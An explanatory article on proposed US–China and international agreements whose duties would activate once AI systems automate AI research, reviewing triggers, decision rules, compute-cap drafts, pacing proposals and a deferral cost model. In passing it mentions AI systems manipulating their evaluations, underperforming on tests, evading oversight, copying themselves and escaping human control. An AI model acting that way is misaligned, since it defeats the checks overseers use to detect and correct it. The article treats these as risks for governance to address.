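# International agreements that activate when AI research automation milestones are reached

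## What is an agreement that activates at an AI research milestone?

An agreement that activates at an AI research milestone is a type of *conditional agreement* between states. Its main duties take effect only once AI systems have automated AI research to a stated degree. Discussion of the idea centres on the United States and China, because the leading AI developers are there.

Suppose that the two governments sign such an agreement early in 2027. At first, companies in San Francisco and Hangzhou train the models they had planned to train, without reports or inspections. Every quarter, each side runs its best AI systems on a sealed set of research tasks, and a joint panel scores the results. For two years, every score falls short of the agreed threshold. In the spring of 2029, a system at an American company passes, the panel confirms the result, and three duties begin in both countries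 at once. Each government must notify the other of any further system that passes, admit evaluators from a joint team to its leading laboratories, and hold the growth of its companies' training runs under an agreed rate. The duties last until the panel finds, in two consecutive reviews, that developers can keep systems of that strength under control.

The particulars are fictional, but a real agreement would need something in each of the same six places.

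The *milestone* is the development the parties care about, which here is AI doing most of a laboratory's research. Two honest observers could disagree about whether a laboratory had reached it, so the treaty's drafters also write a *trigger*, which is a test that stands in for the milestone, together with a rule for deciding that a system has met it. The trigger never matches the milestone exactly. A system could pass every sealed task and still be poor at choosing what to study, and a laboratory could hand most of its research to a system that it never entered for the test.

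*Detection* is how the parties learn that one of them has reached the milestone. In the hypothetical, it depends on each party entering its best system and letting it perform as well as it can, which may not happen. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, according to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*.

The *decision rule* determines who declares that the trigger has been met, and much of an agreement's strength depends on it. If the panel must be unanimous, either government can stop the duties from starting by voting no. Under *automatic activation*, the duties start unless the parties vote to stop them, so no single party can block them. Softer rules leave the decision about whether to act until the trigger is met. For example, IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes American guidelines under which the government would consider moving resources away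 from automated research if risk thresholds were crossed.

The *standby obligation* is a duty that a government accepts now and performs later. The hypothetical has three. The *release condition* is the test that ends or loosens a duty after it takes effect. Few governments would sign an agreement without one, because they would be accepting a slowdown of unknown length. Anthropic's essay gives a similar but shorter list, saying that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates."

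The agreement in the hypothetical has a *shared trigger*, because China took on the duties as well when an American system passed the test. With *separate triggers*, each country takes on the duties only when its own systems pass, so the leading country would slow down first and alone.

### What it means for AI to do AI research

*AI research automation* means AI systems doing AI research and development: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure and overseeing model training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next). IFP makes nearly the same distinction, between software engineering and "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth doing.

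A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives a rough sense of where such a milestone lies. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another and tried again. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and their only meaningful role was to give direction.

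Laboratories automate their research gradually, so any milestone is a threshold that somebody has chosen. Anthropic's staff, for example, first pasted snippets of code out of chatbots, later let agents edit whole files, and by mid-2026 were using agents that handed hours of work to other agents.

Automating AI research may lead to *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is a sceptical essay that quotes this passage, and in it Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is.

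A treaty drafter would have to ask what "recursive self-improvement" means, because usage varies even within one company. In June, Anthropic reserved the term for a system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet". In September, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. Both statements can be true, but a treaty whose trigger read only "when recursive self-improvement begins" would already have activated under the September definition, while it might still be inactive under the June one.

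### Why this milestone is unlike a weapons count

AI research automation differs from the warheads capped by an arms treaty because it contributes to its own growth. Once AI does the research, the research may go faster, and the resulting systems may speed up the next round further. Having more warheads doesn't help a country build the next one, so a country that cheats by hiding ten extra gains only those ten.

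How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on what people still have to do. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With an AI fifty times as fast as people, research goes about twice as fast if the AI does half the work, about 8.5 times as fast at 90%, and about 34 times as fast at 99%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near full automation, and research would move about four times as fast at a 99% trigger as at a 90% trigger, although the two thresholds seem close. Anthropic already met this bottleneck when Claude began writing more code and human review of that code became the constraint.

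The formula is only a sketch. It treats research as labour and leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which Anthropic expects to determine how fast research goes once AI does everything else. IFP considers it a serious possibility that full automation would only keep capabilities growing at their current rate, for instance because useful training data runs short. The early signs lean towards some acceleration. Amodei dates a drastic speed-up to about the summer of 2026, and Salvaggio reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had recently risen as much in one year as they would earlier have risen in two, mostly because of AI assistance. However, IFP noted that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August.

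Even a moderate acceleration in AI progress makes delay more harmful to an agreement between states. Suppose progress runs at four times its old pace after the milestone is reached. If the parties then spend six months arguing about whether the agreement has been triggered, AI will advance as much in that time as it used to in two years. A party that secretly continues its research gains on the same scale, and Anthropic's essay warns that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. This is much of the case for writing down the parties' duties in advance.

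Governments build or order warheads, but private companies would reach an AI research milestone in the ordinary course of improving their products, and a government might learn of it some time afterwards.

### Three things it resembles

The parties to a conditional agreement have already committed to it and it is in force, but its main duties begin only when a specified event occurs, such as an AI research milestone. This differs from a treaty that has not entered into force because too few states have ratified it, which can take years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them can hold it up by doing nothing. An agreement could require both ratifications and a milestone. If its drafters overlook the time needed for ratification, the milestone might arrive before the agreement is in force.

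An immediate ban does not wait for a milestone. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) asks governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". To someone who holds that view, a milestone trigger is a legally defined warning shot. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone could still act after the milestone was reached.

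Some treaty drafts fall between the two. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional treaty", but its condition applies to each model separately. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would need audits, and a network of public institutes could pause its development if the risks were unacceptable. In the treaty drafts the paper reviews, the lowest such threshold ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations. Leading models already exceed that, so oversight would begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

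These agreements most closely resemble company safety commitments, where the "if-then" form took shape. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. Both said that if a model had a certain dangerous capability, the company would have certain protections in place before going further. The same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested extending the idea across the industry in *Coordinated Pausing*, which Scholefield and colleagues review. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause, other developers would hear of it and pause related work too, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The proposal has a shared trigger and a condition for ending the pause, but it applies to companies rather than countries. In 2024, at a summit in Seoul, American and Chinese companies signed the Frontier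 AI Safety Commitments, which IFP cites as a precedent for harmonised guidelines between the two countries.

A company commitment has no second party. The company writes the threshold, usually runs the test itself, and can revise the policy when the threshold comes close. Even if it keeps its word and stops, no other company has to. Anthropic concedes that a pause by one laboratory would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. An agreement between states is meant to fix this, but it raises problems that a company commitment doesn't, above all the need to know what a foreign rival is doing.

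### The legal terms, and the position in December 2026

A *binding treaty* is a written agreement that creates duties under international law. A *political statement* is a declaration by governments that creates expectations but no legal duty. Either can include an if-then clause. "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement by heads of state, appears to be a political statement. Brakel (2026) responded to it for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*.

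*Ratification* is the step after signature by which a state formally consents to a treaty. A US president first needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. *Withdrawal* is lawful exit from a treaty, normally after a period of notice, which is three months for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar clause would matter here because a government that expected the milestone to be reached could give notice before the agreement activated.

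A *framework convention* is a treaty that starts with loosely specified obligations, which later protocols fill in. Scholefield and colleagues give the UN climate convention as an example. Like a conditional agreement, a framework convention postpones the difficult part, but its parties must negotiate each new protocol. The parties to a conditional agreement finish negotiating their duties before they sign.

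No agreement that activates at an AI research milestone is in force as of December 2026. The United States and China have reached other agreements on AI, but nothing that either government has announced names a level of AI research automation or creates a duty when one is reached. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Shortly before the talks, public statements still did not specify what would happen after an alert on the channel (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). They also agreed that humans should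 stay involved in military decisions that use AI, though neither side had explained by late November how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

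## What agreements of this kind have been proposed?

The proposed triggers for an international AI agreement have changed since 2023. Early drafts used computing power, because inspectors can measure it. Later ones used judgements about risk, and in 2026 several authors proposed using the share of AI research that AI systems do. Most authors specify only some of the terms an agreement needs and leave the rest to negotiators.

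### Drafts built on computing power

Andrea Miotti, who in 2026 called for an immediate ban on superintelligence, drafted a treaty article by article in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), taking some principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's limits depend on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Below 10^21 operations, the treaty would leave developers alone. Between 10^21 and 10^24, they would have to show that they had safeguards, such as information security, outside audits and risk estimates. Above 10^24, governments would ban both companies and armies from developing, possessing or using the model. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of training compute.

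A numerical trigger lets the duties apply without anyone first having to judge whether a system is dangerous. Compute is also practical to regulate, as Scholefield and colleagues explain in their review of treaty proposals. It depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can detect and measure it, and suppliers can refuse to sell it.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations, so more of the models it was meant to cover fall below it. Miotti proposes that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who would revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Developers also train with far more compute than they once did. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models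 as posing "systemic risk" if they were trained with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the level at which Miotti would have banned them. Governments that adopted the 2023 thresholds today would have to withdraw the leading models from use.

Article IV of the draft, on emergency response plans, is less outdated. Each government would develop at least one plan for quickly detecting and halting dangerous AI development, for instance by stopping a training run just before or just after it crossed the upper threshold. The plans would also deal with dangerous models already in circulation, for instance by cutting off customers' online access to them. Governments would test the plans regularly.

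An agreement with dormant duties needs such drills more than a ban does, because enforcing a ban gives officials regular practice. Officials with a standby obligation might wait years and discover only when they need to act that nobody has the authority or the technical means to stop a training run. Article IV names no international body that could order a government to use its plan, so each government would decide for itself when an emergency had begun.

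Under Miotti's proposal, governments would negotiate an international agency, which could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Other drafts from the period included a tier between regulation and prohibition, in which a joint laboratory would develop the models. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Tolga Bilge's draft would set up an international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 operations and forbid any above 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed similar tiers based on judgments of risk instead of numbers of operations. A joint laboratory would take over above a "tolerable" level of risk, and all development would stop above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

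### Drafts built on a judgement of risk

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in November 2024. Under the first version, which was very short, a group of countries including at least the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The *AI safety institutes*, which several governments had set up to test advanced models, would determine when AI had reached that point. The Observatory thought that the AI of 2024 was far below it, so the treaty would have placed almost no burden on its members at first.

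During the halt, developers could still build narrow systems, such as climate models or tools for finding new medicines. They could also train general-purpose systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year (one chance in 50,000), which the Observatory gives as the accepted standard for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate such odds for a reactor because they know a lot about how its parts fail, but nobody has comparable knowledge of an AI system. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording the prompts in a test can change the results significantly, and that Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The halt would probably have lasted a long time because the condition for lifting it was so hard to meet.

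In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Observatory, published the fuller version described earlier, which includes a compute threshold, audits and a network of safety institutes that can order a pause. The audits would cover the model and the developer's information security and governance. The compute threshold would only determine which models are audited, and what happens to those models would depend on the audit results.

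Both versions are called "conditional", but the condition in the 2024 version was a single event in the world that would have bound every member at once. The other version requires audits of individual models from the first day. This would give the institutes experience long before they faced a hard case, which is a real advantage, but governments would have to accept the cost and intrusion immediately. They would also have to accept the network's verdicts. If the network decided by majority, it could pause work in a country whose own institute had voted against the pause, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to that.

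Auditors also need a rule about who bears the burden of proof, and Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over this. Luca Righetti argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may still be no help to a novice who wants to build a weapon. Righetti would therefore design tests whose results would persuade policymakers beyond doubt. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to supply positive evidence of safety. The choice matters a great deal between rival governments, because the duties will start late if the accuser must prove danger, but may start at once and never end if the developer must prove safety.

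AI research plays only a small part in the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose. They quote a list of dangerous capabilities for testers to look for, which includes "AI development" along with deception, cyber-offence and acquiring weapons, so an auditor could count ability at AI development against a model. AI research is much more central to *A Narrow Path*, published by Miotti and three co-authors in 2024, which would forbid AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems. That prohibition would apply immediately, rather than when a milestone is reached.

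### A one-month pause and a convention

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, published *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* on 26 January 2026. The piece is a sketch from a line of work he does not plan to continue, and it is mostly argument, with little detail.

MacAskill uses "intelligence explosion" broadly to mean a period in which AI speeds up technology, including AI itself, as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The trigger is the start of that period. Benchmarks would serve as guidelines and could include scores on AI tests, levels of investment in AI and macroeconomic figures. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the period had started, and could decide that it had not even if every benchmark had been met.

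The threshold has to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and before any country is far more powerful than the rest, while rivals can still make effective threats, such as refusing to supply essential equipment. It also has to come late enough that ordinary politicians can see an intelligence explosion approaching and that AI can help the delegates deliberate. MacAskill does not show that any moment meets all these conditions, and AI that can help draft a dozen treaties may already be able to do most of a laboratory's research.

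Once the panel had ruled, the United States would stop frontier AI development for one month, as it had promised in advance, and host a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. MacAskill mainly has China and some European countries in mind. The delegates would give their views, but the United States would probably have the final say, much as it wrote almost the whole text of the UN Charter. China would have no duty to pause, but the chance to attend the convention would give it a reason to.

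Delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, who may have superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, and resources that new technology makes valuable, such as deuterium in the oceans and solar power in space. They would also consider how to protect democracy once governments no longer need human soldiers and police, and what rights, if any, digital minds should have. MacAskill groups these subjects because politicians would face them at about the same time and a treaty on one could interfere with a treaty on another.

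Governments would agree in advance only to pause and to meet. They would then have about four weeks to settle everything else, although MacAskill allows that they could extend the convention. He expects much of the drafting to happen beforehand, as it often does with a new country's constitution, because think tanks would have a known event to prepare for. It seems plausible that drafts would be ready by then, but much less plausible that governments would have finished bargaining. The Marrakesh Agreement, which set up the World Trade Organization and which MacAskill cites as a success, took more than seven years of talks.

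MacAskill's main argument for the plan is that AI progress is gradual and gradual changes rarely force political decisions, whereas a declared threshold gives politicians a date on which to act and campaigners something to rally around. To hold the American government to its promise, MacAskill suggests that machine learning researchers could form a union whose members would keep working past the threshold only if the government kept its word. The trigger weakens this suggestion, because researchers lose much of their bargaining power once AI can do their work.

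MacAskill answers several objections, the most obvious being that the leading country would do better to race ahead than to stop. MacAskill replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal model weights, interrupt the supply of chips or attack first. Political leaders also have reason to be uneasy about an upheaval that could remove them from power, MacAskill argues, and they act on ideology as well as national interest. The point about theft and attack is the strongest, since it gives the leading country something in exchange for pausing. It assumes that rivals would expect to gain more from a month of talks than from a month of espionage. To the objection that a pause gives lagging countries an extra month to steal, MacAskill replies only that joining the convention would be worth more to them.

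The plan also depends on how quickly AI goes from the threshold to overwhelming capability. MacAskill's best guess is several months or a few years. If it took only days or weeks, the delegates would arrive too late. To prepare for that case, governments could agree beforehand to begin the pause as soon as AI crossed the threshold, which would amount to automatic activation. If it took decades, governments could manage through ordinary politics, but MacAskill sees no great harm in having held a convention.

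A related objection is that a front-runner with only a few months' lead might decide that a one-month pause would give up too much of it, and MacAskill concedes that the plan might fail for this reason. IFP estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months. If so, the United States would lose about an eighth of its lead by pausing for a month while China did not.

MacAskill has more difficulty with enforcement. If the United States is about to become far more powerful than everyone else, no other country could make it honour the treaties it signed. MacAskill answers that it might choose to honour them anyway, or that the delegates could negotiate guarantees, such as a rule that further AI development must go through an international collaboration. That rule would be a much bigger concession than the pause itself. MacAskill responds to the objection that the League of Nations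 and the United Nations were both weak by arguing that narrower treaties have done better, such as those on nuclear proliferation, the ozone layer and chemical weapons.

Some critics would call such a plan redundant, because leaders who see an intelligence explosion coming will act without one, and leaders who don't will ignore it. MacAskill thinks advocacy can change how many leaders see the explosion coming. The alternative he takes most seriously is to regulate each of these subjects now, even if only minimally. That would mean acting without the better AI, clearer view of events and larger number of worried politicians expected later, and MacAskill believes a scheduled convention would encourage early regulation anyway.

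An Effective Altruism Forum reader commenting on MacAskill's plan raised the possibility that no intelligence explosion occurs, which MacAskill does not discuss. Governments might then wait for one while the dangers of gradual progress accumulated, or a benchmark might trigger the pause when nothing unusual was happening. The reader also saw a possible benefit in this uncertainty, since countries might promise more if they expect never to have to follow through.

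### The 2026 proposals for pacing

From the summer of 2026, most proposals used the word *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping development. The word comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By August, IFP counted more than 1,300 signatories.

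The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society might then need to buy time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

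The signatories named no threshold or duty, and did not commit anyone to using the tools. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories might have had the regulatory climate in mind. The US government had recently made OpenAI delay the full release of one model, and Anthropic had suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply with export controls. The vague wording presumably also made it easier to collect signatures. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that signing would help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. He wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

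IFP took up the letter in August and proposed an if-then form of pacing, described in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. If a company's automated research crossed a risk threshold, the government would give it incentives to shift computing power and staff to spreading existing AI through the economy, making AI systems safer or strengthening society's defences against them. AI might still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today.

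The thresholds are unfinished, and IFP offers its examples only as illustrations. One measures research automation fairly directly, by how much capabilities improve from one model to the next over a given time. Others concern the results: an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, one that helps to design and make an effective biological weapon cheaply, or a misalignment incident that causes more than a set amount of harm. A government could use any of these thresholds without knowing whether people or AI had done the research.

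IFP recommends that the American and Chinese governments use the AI dialogue then planned for September to develop common guidelines on the risks of automated research. They would also begin discussing which verification technologies to use, and whether to audit each other or have a third party audit both. Countries with national AI institutes would work on the same guidelines, since American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries. These steps would not require anyone to slow down, but IFP intends them to make an agreement possible later if the risks turn out to be real.

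The same report recommends tighter American controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and estimates that in the best case US policy could extend the American lead from eight months to more than two years. IFP argues that a longer lead would allow more time for safety work and give the United States leverage in negotiations. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether an agreement presented as a safety measure was really meant to preserve that lead.

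Before the same dialogue, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to share AI research and find a way to define urgent safety concerns. An agreed definition would need little more to serve as a trigger.

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan, though the steps need not happen in strict order. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Globally, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

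This plan does not depend on a future milestone. Amodei thinks the speed-up of summer 2026 is reason enough to slow down now, so in effect the milestone has already been reached. Amodei sets no fixed length for the slowdown, but thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei also wants pacing to preserve the American lead. Other governments may find this the hardest part to accept, because a country that is behind has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it there. In November, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

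A few days after Amodei's September essay, Wagman (2026) came closer to proposing a conditional agreement in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Shlomit Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and used to head Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. She starts with the problem that restraint makes sense for each government only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. The two governments are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI, but they share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, since neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or speed up the development of its own successors.

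Wagman therefore proposes that they negotiate when to slow AI development, rather than how fast it should move in general. They would agree in advance on warning signs. Wagman suggests rapid growth in how much AI research AI does autonomously, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, sharp advances towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in computing power, and development practices that make it harder for people to see what their systems are doing. If the signs showed AI approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before AI reached it.

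This addresses the risk that governments will act too late if a trigger waits for the dangerous capability itself, but it is less precise. The parties would have to measure and compare how quickly the danger was approaching and how quickly safeguards were improving. They would also have to define "rapid" and "unusual" numerically. Even then, a company might double its computing power because it had more customers, and its government would give that explanation. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance becomes the rational choice. Wagman writes that evaluators of the kind Amodei wants would help inside a laboratory but would not tell the US government what China is doing.

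Other authors have focused on particular parts of the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement to hold back superintelligence without waiting for a milestone, and the law professor Peter Salib has proposed a trade between the rival governments. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses the question of exit. *The scramble*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether governments will prepare at all. Its author expects a US president to call an emergency meeting and make critical decisions quickly, without a multiyear process to build expertise beforehand, and only then to work towards a pacing deal with China. If that is right, a finished draft would still be useful, because officials in a hurry tend to use what is already available.

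### Which proposals name research automation

Only Wagman makes research automation part of the trigger for an agreement between states, and even there it is one of several warning signs. IFP's proposal is the next closest because it would set thresholds for automated research, but IFP has not chosen them, and most of its examples measure harm or dangerous capabilities. *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei give automated research as the reason to act but attach no threshold to it. MacAskill's trigger is a general acceleration of technology, which an expert panel might infer partly from signs of automated research. Miotti's trigger is based on compute. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory used the risk of losing control of AI, and in 2025 Scholefield and colleagues combined compute with an audit of risk.

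None of these proposals sets a level of research automation together with a test for it and a body to declare that AI has reached it. All were written outside China, although most need China to join. The table sets out their terms, which are better evidence of what American and European authors want from an agreement than of what Beijing would accept.

| Proposal | What activates it | Who decides | What begins | How long | Who must join |
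|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Training compute: regulation above 10^21 operations, a ban above 10^24 | The number itself, which governments review yearly | Safeguards, then prohibition; emergency plans from the start | Until an international agency has compelling evidence of safety | Open to all states |
| Existential Risk Observatory, November 2024 | AI too close to escaping human control | AI safety institutes | A halt to potentially unsafe training | Until a developer shows a very low risk, such as 0.002% a year | At least the United States and China |
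| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Training compute, then an unacceptable risk | A network of safety institutes | Audits, then a pause | By implication, while the risk is unacceptable | States that sign the treaty |
| Forethought, January 2026 | The start of an intelligence explosion | An expert panel, with benchmarks as guidelines | An American pause and an international convention | One month, possibly longer | The United States; others may attend if they also pause |
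| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No trigger | No one named | Work on tools for pacing | No term given | The US government, as supporter of an international effort |
| IFP, August 2026 | Risk thresholds for automated research, not yet chosen | American guidelines first, then harmonised ones with China | Incentives to move resources to safety work and wider use of AI | No term given | The United States and China, then countries with AI institutes |
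| Amodei, September 2026 | No trigger; pacing would start now | The governments and companies involved | Coordinated limits on the pace of progress | No fixed term; a year or two gained would help | Democracies, then authoritarian governments where possible |
| Wagman, September 2026 | Agreed warning signs, including growth in autonomous AI research | The two governments settle the signs in advance | Specified development steps slow or pause | By implication, until safeguards catch up | The United States and China |

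## Why postpone obligations instead of accepting them now?

Wagman, IFP and Forethought all take the danger of automated AI research seriously, yet each would let development continue until some later condition is met. The simplest argument for waiting is that a slowdown delays whatever benefits the next AI systems would bring, and that delay would be unnecessary if automated research turned out to be manageable. Under a standby obligation, a government has to fund drafting, testing and drills in advance, but development slows only if the trigger condition is met.

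If obligations are postponed, however, the parties might miss the milestone, or notice it and ignore their obligations. Whether postponement is worth that risk depends on how reliable the trigger is, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how reliable it would have to be.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that the danger is real with probability *p*, that a disaster causes a loss of *L*, and that a slowdown causes a loss of *C* but always prevents the disaster. If the danger is real, the parties detect the milestone and obey the agreement with probability *q*. If the danger is not real, the trigger still fires with probability *f*.

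Under an immediate treaty, the parties pay *C* whatever happens. Under a deferred one, their expected cost is

*p*(*qC* + (1 − *q*)*L*) + (1 − *p*)*fC*

Deferral is therefore cheaper on average when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C* > *p*(1 − *q*)(*L* − *C*)

The left side is the slowdown the parties avoid when there is no danger and no false alarm. The right side is the extra loss when the danger is real and the trigger fails.

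With *C* = 1, *L* = 20, *p* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 3.8(1 − *q*), so *q* must exceed about 0.811. This is demanding because *q* combines detection with obedience. If the parties have a 90% chance of detecting the milestone and then a 90% chance of obeying, *q* is 0.81, just below the threshold.

The required *q* depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If *L* is 100, *q* must exceed 0.96, and for someone who has human extinction in mind, hardly any trigger would be good enough. If *L* is 20 but the danger is only half as likely, 0.57 is enough. False alarms matter less, since raising *f* from 0.1 to 0.5 in the original example raises the required *q* only from 0.81 to 0.89. Disagreements about deferral may come from different estimates of *p* and *L*, which treaty drafting can't settle.

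All of this assumes that governments would sign an immediate treaty and keep it. Suppose instead that they do so with probability *r*, that they sign a deferred treaty with probability *s*, and that nobody slows down without a treaty. With the original figures, deferral is then better when *s*(3.8*q* − 0.08) > 3*r*. This requires *q* to exceed 0.42 if an immediate treaty is half as likely as a deferred one, and 0.18 if it is a fifth as likely. Deferral can therefore be better even with a rather unreliable trigger, but the case for it depends heavily on whether governments would accept postponed duties more readily than immediate ones.

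### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

One reason to think they would comes from *The Reason of Rules* (1985), in which the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan asked how people who would fight over almost any particular policy can still agree on general rules. In their example, a dairy farmer will oppose a cut in milk subsidies because it costs him money, but might support a rule against political interference in all prices because he cannot easily tell whether he would gain or lose by it. The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for anyone to predict whether it will benefit them.

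Brennan and Buchanan call this the *veil of uncertainty*. People behind it tend to guard against the worst outcomes and to accept arrangements they could live with wherever they ended up. For example, almost everyone would reject a rule that let one citizen, chosen by lot, decide who goes to prison, even though each person had the same chance of being chosen. The idea resembles the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Rawls's veil is a thought experiment, whereas Brennan and Buchanan's negotiators know who they are but cannot predict how the rule will affect them.

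The political scientist Oran Young brought the idea into the study of international bargaining in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) and *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991). RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022) applies similar reasoning to space law. Diplomats drafted the Outer Space Treaty in 1966, before anyone could mine the Moon. RAND argues that if some country's company had already found platinum there, the discovery would have biased them.

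For AI, the argument is that neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure which of them will be ahead when the milestone arrives. A slowdown that starts tomorrow would clearly hurt the country now in the lead, but one that starts in three years might restrain either side's front-runner. A shared trigger therefore gives each government some protection if the other pulls ahead.

*Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* (Kolstad 2005) models this idea with two countries that share a pollution problem. Chance sets each country's benefit from a clean-up between 0 and 1. Full cooperation gives the largest total gain but can leave one country worse off than if each had acted alone. Kolstad measures the difficulty of agreeing by the payment needed to persuade that country to join. If the two negotiate before they learn their benefits, a country needs a payment only if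 its costs are less than half the other's. If they negotiate afterwards and have equal costs, a country needs a payment whenever the other's benefit is more than about 1.4 times its own. On the model's assumptions, one of them needs a payment about 71% of the time.

Historical evidence is less favorable to the theory. Kolstad cites Richard Cooper, who studied a century of public health agreements and concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while the costs are positive and the benefits uncertain. A veil of uncertainty makes it harder for countries to quarrel over shares, but it also makes it harder for them to see a reason to cooperate. Kolstad's model also leaves out contingent, or conditional, agreements, in which duties depend on how events turn out. Kolstad thinks these would remove most of the bargaining problem but that political realities make them unlikely.

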